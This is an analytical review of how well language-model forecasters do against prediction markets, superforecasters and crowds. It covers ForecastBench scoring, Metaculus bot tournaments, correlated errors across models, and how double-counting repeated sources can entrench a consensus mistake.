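All four models gave a separate record far more weight than a second speaker relying on the same record. When asked directly, they matched reports to their original records at least 97% of the time. They did not use this knowledge consistently. The first column should be close to zero, but Claude Opus 4.7 became more likely to accept a repeated report and GPT-6 Sol became less likely to. In a set of cases arranged differently, replacing a shared record with separate ones moved GPT-6 Sol's answers by 0.7 points, compared with 70.2 for GPT-5.4.

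Some models used the evidence more when the prompt spelled it out. In two older Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, swapping the records originally moved answers by 1.0 and 4.6 points. Restating the relevant facts just before the question raised these shifts to 25.6 and 13.6 points. When the prompt listed the facts by source and added a rule to consider past reliability and not count repeated evidence twice, the shift rose to about 65 points in both models. A nine-billion-parameter model stayed below one point throughout. In a separate test, restating the counts made no difference to Qwen3.8-27B.

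This rule probably worked better than Pradhan and Goley's general instruction because the models had less to work out. The prompt already listed the records as simple counts, and following the rule only meant using them. Checking a confidence interval requires the model to notice a problem that nobody has pointed out.

### From invented cases to real forecasts

GPT-5.4 took part in two of the experiments and judged sources unevenly. A dissenter who described a method and gave valid statistics moved its estimate more than halfway from the consensus, but a better track record hardly affected its choices. A better-informed minority would therefore influence GPT-5.4 more by writing like an analyst than by having usually been right. This is bad for forecasting because anyone with an interest in the outcome can imitate an analyst's writing more easily than they can fake a good record.

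GPT-6 Sol acts on a source's better record, at least when the record is in the prompt, whereas earlier research found that models recognised the better record without acting on it. Newer models are not always better at this, though. Qwen3.8-27B ignored the records completely, while its predecessor, Qwen3.6-27B, used them slightly.

The strong repetition effect that Schuster and colleagues found may also be partly out of date. The models they tested had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, and most of the newer large models in Zhang and colleagues' test were less affected by repetition. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison. Neither of these experiments tested Pradhan and Goley's finding about impossible statistics, so they give no reason to think it is out of date.

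Real forecasting is harder than these invented cases in two ways. Web pages rarely include their sources' track records, so an agent would have to look up old predictions and check them. News sites also often don't make clear that they all rely on the same interview or market price. But real forecasters have knowledge that the invented cases deliberately removed, such as how often threatened strikes go ahead, and this could protect them from a persuasive but unreliable source.

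Liu and colleagues gave three models, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B, real web pages that disagreed about 100 contentious questions. Just over half of the claims in the models' answers were supported by at least one page and contradicted by another. Models got credit for acknowledging both sides, so many of these claims were probably too confident. Asking for balanced answers lowered the share by at most two percentage points. But these were smaller models, and the questions were often matters of opinion, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design.

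None of these experiments scored a forecast against an outcome. A more direct test would use resolved questions on which sources had disagreed, and compare a model's Brier scores with and without the sources' track records in the prompt. For the Nigerian strike, the record would list the union's past threats and whether a strike followed each one.

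## Do language models add anything to the crowd's forecast?

A language model that sees a market price can score well just by repeating it. To find out whether the model adds anything, researchers need resolved questions and a record of the crowd's forecast when the model answered. ForecastBench has both, so much of the argument has been about its scores.

### How ForecastBench compares forecasts with the market

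Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which software writes from public statistics. An example is whether a share price will be higher on a certain date. The other half are market questions, which come from Polymarket, Metaculus, Manifold and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, thinks market questions are in some ways the better test of human-like skill, because they often need judgment about one-off events. Dataset questions favour models, which can look up a lot of data quickly. Only market questions come with a crowd forecast, so we need them to test whether a model improves on the crowd.

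The shown price is ten days old by the time forecasts are due, and the scoring uses the newer price from the due date. If *p* is the forecast, *c* is that newer price and *y* is the outcome, a forecaster's adjusted score is the average of

(*p* − *y*)² − (*c* − *y*)².

Subtracting the market's error allows for some questions being harder than others. A score of zero matches the market, and a negative score beats it. ForecastBench then converts the result into a Brier Index, on which higher is better:

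100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + *C*)),

where *C* is the market's average squared error on all resolved market questions. Answering 50% every time gives an index of about 50.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) used the data published by 11 August to calculate the score a forecaster would get by copying the price.

| Forecaster | Adjusted score | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi AI's best entry | −0.022 | 76.6 |
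| Superforecaster median | −0.017 | 75.6 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 0 | 72.3 |
| Copying the shown price | 0.008 | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the shown price | 0.025 | 68.1 |
| ForecastBench's own models, without it | 0.158 | 51.5 |

The two copying scores differ because the newer price reflects ten more days of news. None of the prompts included that price, though a system with search tools could have looked it up.

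### The claim that models match superforecasters

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the benchmark overall. The leading system, from the forecasting software company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model analyse their reasoning. It was also the first to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions.

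"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equally accurate". The institute calculated how often a gap as large as the observed one would arise by chance if a system and the superforecasters were equally good. This would happen 41% of the time for Cassi's system and 14% to 16% of the time for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results are consistent with equal accuracy, but also with a modest lead for either side.

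The comparison is also indirect, because the superforecasters and the AI systems answered different questions. The superforecasters answered one set in July 2024, and 57 of their market questions have resolved. ForecastBench therefore compares how far each group beat the market on its own questions, which could mislead if the market is easier to beat on some questions than on others.

Dominus found that the average entry did best relative to the market when the price was near 50% and worst when it was near 0 or 100%. The difference was twice the superforecasters' lead over the market, but the pattern was much weaker among stronger forecasters. Using the stronger forecasters' results to allow for the superforecasters' mix of questions changed the superforecasters' adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179, so the mix of easy and hard questions doesn't explain the apparent parity.

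A change in the accuracy of market prices would be harder to correct for. If prices have become more accurate since 2024, beating them by the same margin now takes more skill, so the comparison understates how good the AI systems are. It overstates how good they are if prices have become less accurate.

Within days, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise as news arrives. The objection is fair. The Good Judgment Project's experiments found that teamwork made forecasters considerably more accurate, so the benchmark probably understates what a team of superforecasters can do. Good Judgment also objected that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record,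 are really dataset questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), published on 19 November, still cites the July result as the evidence for parity on ForecastBench, which suggests that the new round's results were not out by then.

Good Judgment's other objection is that models may be copying the prices in their prompts. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported an earlier round of results in which GPT-4.5 was the most accurate model but still less accurate than the superforecasters. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts.

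A correlation that high leaves very little room to improve on the price. Suppose prices are calibrated and a model improves on them by making well-judged adjustments, so that *p* = *c* + *u*, where *c* is now the shown price. The Brier score then falls by the average of *u*². If the correlation between *p* and *c* is ρ, that average is

Var(*c*) × (1/ρ² − 1).

With a standard deviation of 0.35 for prices and a correlation of 0.994, the model could gain at most about 0.0015, less than a tenth of the superforecasters' lead over the market, unless it corrects an error that all prices share, such as the overpricing of long shots. Such a correction could gain more because it hardly affects the correlation. GPT-4.5 is an old model, though, and its correlation is not evidence about Cassi's system.

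### How many entries beat the price?

Dominus tested the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions. After a correction for running so many tests, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market and none was significantly more accurate.

The correction is necessary because luck alone would make a few entries look better than the market. About 90 entries had not clearly lost to it. If all of them were exactly as accurate as the market, around two would still appear to beat it at the usual 95% level. Two entries appeared to beat it at that level: Cassi's system and the superforecaster median.

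Dominus used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which keeps the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%. The method ranks the results by *p*-value and compares the *k*th smallest with 0.05*k*/527. The best result, Cassi's, had a *p*-value of 0.004, far above its limit of 0.0001. It was also above the limit of 0.0006 that would apply if only the 90 plausible entries were counted.

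Dominus argues that these two results can still fairly be considered without the correction, because other people had singled out both forecasters weeks earlier. This argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, whose *p*-value was 0.017, because they had earned their title in other tournaments before ForecastBench existed. It is much less convincing for Cassi's system, which the Forecasting Research Institute singled out because it ranked so high on the same leaderboard. Most of the results behind that rank were probably also included in the August test.

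The 442 losses also make models look worse than they are, because the test compared them with a newer price than the one in the prompt. Copying the price in the prompt would have lost to the newer price by 0.0076. On the published leaderboard, 239 of 273 entries scored no better than copying the newer price, while 204, about three quarters, scored no better than copying the price in the prompt.

Small leads are also hard to detect. The superforecasters' lead of 0.0173 has a 95% interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354, based on 57 questions. With the same noise per question, a system with a real lead of 0.005 would need about 650 questions before we could expect its interval to exclude zero. Some entries may therefore have a small lead over the market that no one can show yet.

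### With and without the price

ForecastBench gives the clearest evidence of how much models rely on the price, because it runs the same models on the same questions with and without the price in the prompt. These are its own baseline models, which lack the tools that outside competitors use. Across 2,916 pairs of forecasts in 30 runs, adding the price improved the score in 29 runs, by a median of 15.7 index points.

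These models did little better than answering 50% every time when they weren't shown the market price. When they were shown it, their own reasoning led them to forecasts less accurate than the price itself. That is to be expected when a model adjusts a market price without any news that traders lack.

The superforecasters also saw the market price on all 90 of their market questions, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." This makes the comparison with AI systems fairer, but it means that the superforecasters' score also measures how well they improved on a crowd forecast, rather than how well they would have done without one.

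Several of the best AI entries stay close to market prices. One anonymous entry in the top 30 was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of its forecasts, and several others were that close on 40% to 60% of theirs. These entries may be copying the price, but half of all market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. When an event is nearly certain, a forecaster who had never seen the price would often give a very similar probability.

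### Why copying earns different scores in different papers

Copying the crowd is a useful standard only if everyone knows what score it gets, but published scores vary widely. The table shows three of them on both scales.

| Source | Questions | Brier score for copying | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alur and colleagues | 76 from July 2024 | 0.096 | 69.0 |
| Dominus | All resolved by August 2026 | 0.085 | 70.9 |
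| Murphy | 200 from autumn 2025 | 0.034 | 81.5 |

The last row comes from Murphy (2026), *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*. An index of 78 would be well above the index for copying the crowd's forecast on the first two sets of questions, and well below it on Murphy's.

Most of the difference probably arose because Murphy's questions were closer to settled. A calibrated price *c* has an expected Brier score of *c*(1 − *c*), so a crowd would score 0.034 if every question had a price of about 3.5%, and 0.096 if every price were about 11%.

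Scores also drift over time. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' published index fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts and adjusted score stayed the same. The market's average error *C* rose by 37% as harder questions resolved, which lowered everyone's index. It would therefore be a mistake to compare a new model's score with a superforecaster score from an earlier month.

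Murphy avoided these problems by comparing each system with the crowd on the same questions. Murphy's agent, which keeps a running summary of its evidence and current probability, beat the crowd by 2.3 index points on market questions. xAI's Grok 4.20 and the outcome-trained Foresight-32B did slightly worse than the crowd on the 100 questions each had answered. None of these differences was statistically significant. The agent had a clear advantage only on dataset questions, where it was compared with simple base rates.

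### Losing to the price and still improving it

A forecast can be less accurate than the market price and still contain information that the price lacks. To measure this, Alur and colleagues combined their system's forecast *p* with the market price *c* as *wp* + (1 − *w*)*c*, and found the weight *w* that gave the best Brier score on resolved questions:

*w* = average of (*p* − *c*)(*y* − *c*) / average of (*p* − *c*)².

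The numerator is positive if events tend to happen more often than the price implies when the model is above the price, and less often when it is below. A weight of one third means that when the model is 30 points above the price, the best forecast is 10 points above it. (Alur and colleagues kept the weight between 0 and 1.)

The same weight can be written in terms of the two Brier scores. If *B*ₚ is the model's score, *B*꜀ is the market's and *G* is the average of (*p* − *c*)², then

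*w* = ½ − (*B*ₚ − *B*꜀) / (2*G*).

If the model and the market are equally accurate, each gets half the weight. If the model is less accurate, it still gets some weight as long as its Brier score exceeds the market's by less than *G*. This weight is the same as in the earlier formula for combining two forecasts, but written with quantities a researcher can measure directly.

Alur and colleagues tried it on two sets of questions.

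| | Busy markets | ForecastBench market questions |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 1,610 | 76 |
| Model's Brier score | 0.126 | 0.075 |
| Market's Brier score | 0.111 | 0.097 |
| Weight on the model (95% interval) | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47) | 0.87 (0.42 to 1.00) |
| Brier score of the combination | 0.106 | 0.079 |

The busy markets were about politics, economics and technology. The system was less accurate than the market price there, but giving it a third of the weight in a combined forecast lowered the Brier score by about 0.005. The scores imply that the system's forecast typically differed from the price by about 21 percentage points, so the combined forecast differed from it by about seven.

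On ForecastBench, the model received most of the weight, but that result is harder to interpret because there were only 76 questions, and the combination did slightly worse than the model alone on questions not used to calculate the weights. The model's input also included the market price, so its forecasts already reflected some of the market's information. Without the price, the model scored 0.085, still better than the market's 0.097, so its forecasts apparently contained information that the prices did not reflect.

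The model improved on the price only when it could also search. On the same questions, it scored 0.103 with the price but no search, which was worse than copying the price, and 0.075 with both. A model seems to need news as well as the price to improve on it.

The two sets of questions probably gave such different weights because of who was trading. Many ForecastBench questions come from sites with no real money at stake, where informed people have less reason to correct a wrong forecast. In busy markets, informed traders have usually corrected such errors already.

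The weight of one third is the best available estimate of what a model adds to a busy market, but it is uncertain. The 1,610 forecasts cover only 322 markets, at five dates each, and forecasts on the same market share an outcome. If the interval doesn't allow for this, it is too narrow. The events were already over, so search results could have revealed some answers. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.7% of results did, and found that the system's ForecastBench score changed by less than 1% even under pessimistic assumptions about these leaks. In a live test, where leaks are impossible, the system scored 0.100 and the market 0.111, but only 64 markets had closed.

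The system also dates from 2025. A current one would probably be more accurate, but traders can use current models too, and if the market price already reflects those models' forecasts, another model can add less.

This measure also changes how to read Dominus's results, in which ForecastBench's own models scored about 0.017 worse than the price they were shown. The formula gives them some weight only if their forecasts typically differed from the price by more than √0.017, or about 13 points. If they differed by less, moving the price toward their forecasts would have made it less accurate. If a leaderboard published each model's average squared gap from the price beside its score, anyone could calculate the weight. Some of the 442 entries that lost to the market might improve its forecast when combined with it.

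### Federal Reserve decisions

Interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve are a hard test because traders in large financial markets follow them closely and have a lot of money at stake. The Financial Times compared an AI forecasting system, the market and superforecasters on decisions from November 2024 onwards, with controls to keep the AI from knowing the results. According to Good Judgment, the AI did about as well as the market, while superforecasters beat it.

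The AI's written reasons help explain its result. Before the April 2026 meeting, it said it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A week before the September 2025 meeting, it listed Polymarket and a tool that derives probabilities from futures prices as its starting points. The market then put the chance of a rate cut in the low 90s, the AI put it below 90% and the superforecasters put it at 100%, and the Federal Reserve did cut rates.

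Good Judgment concludes that an AI anchored to market trackers will follow the market when it overreacts. Its example is the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when futures prices swung towards no further rate rises but superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and were right. A system would not have this problem if it researched the rate decision without seeing the market price and its forecast was then combined with that price.

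The test is also small, covering roughly a dozen decisions, because the Federal Reserve holds only eight scheduled meetings a year. One correct forecast of the September cut can't show that 100% certainty was justified. Forecasting 100% instead of 92% improved the Brier score by only 0.0064, and would have worsened it by 0.15 if there had been no cut.

### Are trading profits better evidence?

Trading profits could in principle show directly whether a model adds information to a price, because a trader should be able to make money from that information. With a weight of one third on the model, a trader who bought whenever its forecast was 21 points above the price would gain about seven cents a share on average, before fees.

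Reported trading profits are much weaker evidence than this, partly because founders whose systems lose money have little reason to tell anyone. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* relays founders' accounts of one AI turning $35 into $2 million on Kalshi and another beating the stock market by 25%, and concedes that luck may have played a part.

The Kalshi result could be luck. In a game with fair odds, the chance of turning $35 into $2 million is at most 35 in 2,000,000, or about one in 57,000. Any one trader named beforehand would be very unlikely to do it. But if 1.72 million people tried, as many as there are accounts in the Polymarket study by Gomez-Cram's team, about 30 could succeed without any skill, and only those winners would be in the news.

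Even a real profit may come from executing trades well, or from a forecast that was on the right side of the price but far too confident. A Brier score covers every question the model answered, including those on which it would have lost money, so it is harder to select only the successes. A complete record of trades, published as they happened and starting before anyone knew the results, would be much better evidence than a story about one account.

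### Forecasts that bots could not copy

Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI systems, called bots, compete with a team of ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, analyzes the spring tournament, in which the two sides had 99 questions in common. Metaculus kept the professionals' forecasts private, so the bots could not copy them. The professionals had three days per question and could read each other's forecasts and comments, so Good Judgment's objection about people working alone does not apply here. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes, so they had slightly newer information.

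Metaculus chose the ten bots by their scores on other questions and took the median of their forecasts. For a yes/no question that resolved yes, the bots' score against the professionals was

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability).

The table converts the average scores into probabilities by showing what probability the bots would typically give the actual outcome if the professionals gave it 70%.

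| Bot team | Average score against professionals | Bots' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best, second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 57% |
| Ten best, spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Ten best, summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |
| All 274, summer 2026 | −12.08 | 62% |

In both 2026 tournaments, chance could easily explain the gap between the professionals and the ten best bots. The spring result had a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37, which corresponds to 67% to 72% in the last column. Good Judgment wrote in July that the professionals were winning every tournament "by a large margin", but these later results make that claim out of date.

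In these tournaments, the best individual people still outscore the best individual bots. In the spring, nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot. In the summer, Wilson found that four did. Results from the Metaculus Cup, a public contest between people and bots, are more mixed. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that two people finished ahead of the best bot in the spring cup, but that a bot was leading the summer cup on 20 August, when AI systems held five of the top ten places. (De Neufville works with Preseen, whose bot came third in the spring.) With only about fifty questions in a cup, the rankings depend a good deal on luck.

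The team of all 274 bots did badly because most bots are much weaker than the best ten, and a median counts every bot equally. The pattern was the same in the spring tournament, where the best bot alone scored −4.51, teams of two to ten scored around −2, and larger teams did steadily worse until scores levelled off at about fifty bots. A small group of bots with a good record therefore beats the whole crowd, as Mannes and colleagues found with people.

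These tournaments compare bots with a small elite of professionals, so they don't directly show whether bots improve on a crowd forecast. But they suggest that combining bots with professionals would help. The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, while the bots often won by larger margins, so two teams of about equal accuracy disagreed quite often.

Wilson's prompt-tuning experiment is a reason to prefer tests like these. In that experiment, a prompt that moved a model closer to the community forecast seemed to make the model less accurate on real outcomes.

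### Closer to the experts or to the community?

If models only repeated popular opinion, their forecasts should stay close to the crowd's even where specialists disagree with it. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) allows a rough check of this. The group regularly asks political scientists about the state of American democracy, and in July it surveyed 568 of them and compared their answers with forecasts from Metaculus users and AI systems.

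| Subject | Political scientists | Metaculus community | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' rating of US democracy, from 0 to 100 | 60 in July | 51 by the end of 2026 | 56 by the end of 2026 |
| Two or more losers of close governor or Senate races refuse to concede | Little chance | Little chance | More likely |
| Fraud or foreign interference claims block certification of an election | Extremely unlikely | Extremely unlikely | Extremely unlikely |
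| Justice Department investigates or prosecutes a leading opposition figure in 2027–28 | Somewhat likely | – | Somewhat likely |

The AI systems' forecasts differed from the community's. Mantic and FutureSearch both forecast 56 for the rating, five points above the Metaculus forecast and four below the experts' current rating. Their forecasts on refusals to concede differed from those of both the community and the experts.

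The models didn't necessarily agree with the experts on the rating, because the experts were describing democracy in July, while the forecasters were predicting what experts would say at the end of the year. An expected fall from 60 to 56 may just reflect earlier surveys, in which the rating had been between 54 and 58 since September 2025. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) also shows that Mantic made its forecasts on 16 June, before the July survey, while the Metaculus probabilities date from 11 August.

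A model whose forecasts were close to the experts' could still be inaccurate. Bright Line Watch has found that its experts tend to be too pessimistic about such events, and adjusts their probabilities accordingly. Experts also answered questions about only six of the events, which is too few to find a general pattern. The comparison does show that AI systems sometimes produce their own forecasts on a subject where the community's forecast is public, but only outcomes can show whether those forecasts are better.

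### Questions with no crowd forecast

All these comparisons require a crowd or panel that has already answered the question. Alexander points out that prediction markets cover only a few popular questions, and hiring superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A model that was only as good as a crowd would still add a great deal on questions nobody has forecast.

However, accuracy on market questions may not carry over to conditional forecasts, such as how a party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Many decisions depend on these forecasts, but markets seldom offer them, partly because they have to refund everyone if the condition isn't met. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Researchers there expect gradual improvement and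 think models are still behind the best superforecasters on such questions. They are preparing a new test, which would measure models on questions that rarely have a market price to copy.

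## When models repeat and spread the errors of the consensus

A model that improves one person's forecasts could still make the crowd less accurate once thousands of people, including traders, rely on it. Different models may make the same mistakes, so that their agreement looks like stronger evidence than it is. They may also count one opinion many times because many pages repeat it. Their forecasts may then feed into market prices and published text, which other models use as input.

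### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random from the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key, because accurate models that gave the same correct answer would be marked wrong.

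Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a similar pattern in forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 resolved Metaculus questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro measured the errors against yes/no outcomes, so luck inflates this figure. The Metaculus community's Brier score on these questions was 0.084. Suppose that was all luck. Spiro's figures imply that the models' errors had a variance of about 0.163 and a covariance of about 0.125, so taking out the luck leaves a correlation of

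(0.125 − 0.084) / (0.163 − 0.084) ≈ 0.5.

That is still a lot of shared error for models from three competing companies.

Part of the overlap comes from preference training, which trains a model towards answers that people or other models prefer. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested copies of the same model on TruthfulQA's questions about popular misconceptions. Preference training raised the correlation between the copies' errors from 0.56 to 0.80 in the eight-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter version. Both versions also became more accurate.

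Searching the web doesn't help much if every model finds the same misleading page. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested three models as oracles, which decide how a market should pay out. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. The study attributes these shared errors to retrieved evidence that was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading.

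Forecasting bots often share a design as well. Metaculus ran 62 of the 173 bots in its spring 2026 tournament, nearly all with the same prompt. Many outside builders start from a default template that includes a method for combining forecasts, according to *Programming Prescience* (2026), which includes interviews with some of them.

### How many independent forecasters is a crowd of models worth?

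By the earlier formula, averaging *n* forecasts whose personal errors have variance *s*² and correlation *r* leaves an error variance of *s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*), apart from any shared bias. The average of *m* independent forecasters has a variance of *s*²/*m*. Setting these equal gives the number of independent forecasters that the group is worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

*m* never exceeds 1/*r*, however large the group is. If the 274 bots in Metaculus's summer tournament had errors with a correlation of 0.6, they would be worth 274 / (1 + 273 × 0.6) = 1.66 independent forecasters. Just five of them would be worth 1.47.

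*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families were equivalent to about two independent votes. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. All nine agreed on 319 items, and on those they matched the human majority 91% of the time. If their errors had been independent, their unanimous answers would almost never have been wrong. By the same measure, human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset.

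| Models | Task | Error correlation | Worth in independent forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B (Begin and colleagues) | Popular misconceptions | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Ten models from different families (Begin and colleagues) | Popular misconceptions | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| Three models, with luck taken out (Spiro) | Forecasting | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Nine models (Kohli) | Language inference | 0.39 | 2.2 |

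*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models judging AI answers were worth about 3.5 independent judges. The figure varies with the task and the models.

Adding more copies of the same model barely improves accuracy. When Begin and colleagues had 5, 10, 20 or 40 copies of Llama trade with one another on a simulated market, the market was right 66% to 70% of the time, no better than one copy alone.

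A group equivalent to only 1.5 independent forecasters can still forecast well if each member is accurate, but agreement among its members adds little evidence that the forecast is right. A person who asks three chatbots about a lawsuit and gets 80% from each learns only slightly more than by asking one.

### Which models are worth adding?

The formula suggests looking for forecasters whose errors differ. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) measured what each member contributed to Mantic's best team of five forecasts, which included one from Grok 4. Replacing Grok 4 with the best alternative lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points on Metaculus's scale, while replacing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model by itself. The test had 113 questions and no confidence intervals, so the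 ranking is more reliable than the sizes of the gaps.

Sampling one model repeatedly is a poor substitute for combining different models. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) had models estimate weights and prices from photographs. Combining different models helped, but raising each model's temperature to vary its answers brought no significant benefit. Agents can also be given different articles to read. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) points out that agents with identical evidence make nearly identical errors, but if the evidence is split among them, some of their error is independent and averaging can cancel it.

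Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, tested a larger ensemble against people. Fifteen models without web search forecast questions from Manifold, a site where people bet play money. Every model was less accurate than the market had been at that model's training cutoff, with a Brier score 1.6 to 2.6 times as high. This comparison is harsh on the newest models because about three quarters of the questions had resolved by their cutoffs, so the market prices for those questions were already closing prices. GPT-5.4 had an earlier cutoff, when few questions had resolved, and still scored 0.347 against the market's 0.204.

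On 94 questions that resolved after all 15 models' cutoffs, the plain average of their forecasts scored 0.313, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Using weights learned from earlier questions improved the score to 0.241. Douven found that models whose errors differed from the others' tended to get larger weights, and that the weights were unrelated to accuracy.

Douven concludes that the learned method works by exploiting differences between models. That may be right, but with 15 models a correlation as large as the one between weight and independence (0.48) would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The gain may also come largely from avoiding extreme probabilities. A formula that uses only two of the models and always gives a probability between 27% and 73% scored 0.243. None of these models could search, so we can infer little from the results about current forecasting agents,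 but they do show that 15 models with the same gap in their knowledge can agree on a bad forecast.

### Are these the crowd's mistakes?

Combining model and human forecasts should help correct errors that models share but people don't make, but it may not correct errors that models learned from people. Spiro compared the errors of models and the Metaculus community by subject. On technology questions, the models' probabilities were too high by 0.249 on average, and the community's had been too high by 0.250 before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Across five subjects, the models' and the community's average errors had a correlation of 0.87.

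This fits the idea that models absorb popular errors from their training text, but there are only five subjects, and the technology figure for people is based on just 16 questions. On questions that resolved later, the correlation was −0.28, a change that could easily be due to chance. The models' Brier scores were also about twice the community's, which means the community did not share many of the models' mistakes.

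### One opinion counted many times

Even people who reason sensibly can all copy the same mistake. Abhijit Banerjee explained how in 1992, and so did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, who called it an information cascade.

Suppose people choose in turn between two restaurants. Each person has a private clue, such as a friend's advice, that points to the better restaurant two times out of three. Each person can see what earlier diners chose, but not the clues those diners had.

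1. The first person follows their own clue.
2. The second person's clue either agrees with the first person's choice or balances it. In both cases, suppose they follow their own clue.
3. If the first two chose the same restaurant, the third person sees two clues in its favour and has at most one against it. They join the others whatever their own clue says.
4. The fourth person knows that the third person's choice revealed nothing, so they are in the same position and do the same. So does everyone after them.

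The first two people are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. Otherwise, their clues cancel out and the process starts again with the next two people. The crowd therefore settles on the worse restaurant (1/9) / (5/9) = 20% of the time, however many people join the queue. If 101 people each voted based on their own clue instead, the majority would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

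Probabilities reveal more than choices do. If the first person says 67%, a second person with a matching clue can say 80%, and a third can work out both clues from those numbers. But the third person has to know that the 80% already reflects the first person's clue. Someone who treats the two numbers as separate evidence multiplies odds of 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 and gets 89%.

A language model runs the same risk when it reads ten articles that each quote a market price of 70%. Together, the articles contain only one forecast. A model that starts from even odds and treats the articles as ten separate pieces of evidence will answer 99.98%. A real model is unlikely to go that far, though many models give extra weight to a claim that appears twice in the prompt. The articles may also have helped set the price, in which case the model counts the same news again when it reads the price.

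Letting models discuss their forecasts can spread a mistake in a similar way. In the oracle study, discussion made the results worse because models that had been right accepted persuasive but wrong arguments. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of the same model. It also reports that agents with different evidence revised their forecasts more substantially than agents that had all read the same pages.

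### How long an error in a price survives

Copying slows down the correction of an error. Suppose that at each step, a share *s* of the new price comes from the old price, and the rest comes from an informed estimate *v*:

new price = *s* × old price + (1 − *s*)*v*.

Subtracting *v* from both sides shows that the gap between price and estimate is multiplied by *s* at each step. After *t* steps, *s*ᵗ of the original error remains. The table shows this for a price that starts 20 points too high.

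| Share copied from the last price | Error left after three steps | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 2.5 points |
| 0.9 | 73% | 14.6 points |

If *s* is below 1, copying alone delays the correction of an error but doesn't prevent it. A shared mistake in the informed estimate is worse, because the price settles on it. If every well-equipped trader uses a model that puts the probability of a strike ten points too high, the price will end up ten points too high even without any copying.

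Errors in market prices can last a long time. Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi, in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, shifted prices at random in 817 prediction markets and could still see the effect 60 days later.

### How AI trading changes what a price reveals

*The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) shows how better forecasts could make prices reveal less of what informed people have discovered. For example, an investor might visit a company's supplier and find that orders are unexpectedly strong. If AI can already predict most of the company's sales from public records, this clue changes the investor's forecast less, so they trade less on it and the price reflects less of it.

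In Shimao's model, the size of the trade for each unit of the clue is β/(γ*v*), where β is how much the clue moves the forecast, γ is the investor's caution and *v* is the uncertainty that remains. Better AI lowers β, which shrinks the trade, but also lowers *v*, which enlarges it. Suppose the clue's error, the unpredictable part of the payoff and the uncertainty left by public data each have a variance of 1. Then β is 0.5 and *v* is 1.5, so β/*v* is 0.33. If AI halves the uncertainty left by public data, β falls to 0.33 but *v* falls only to 1.33, so β/*v* falls to 0.25 and the investor trades a quarter less on the same clue from visiting the supplier.

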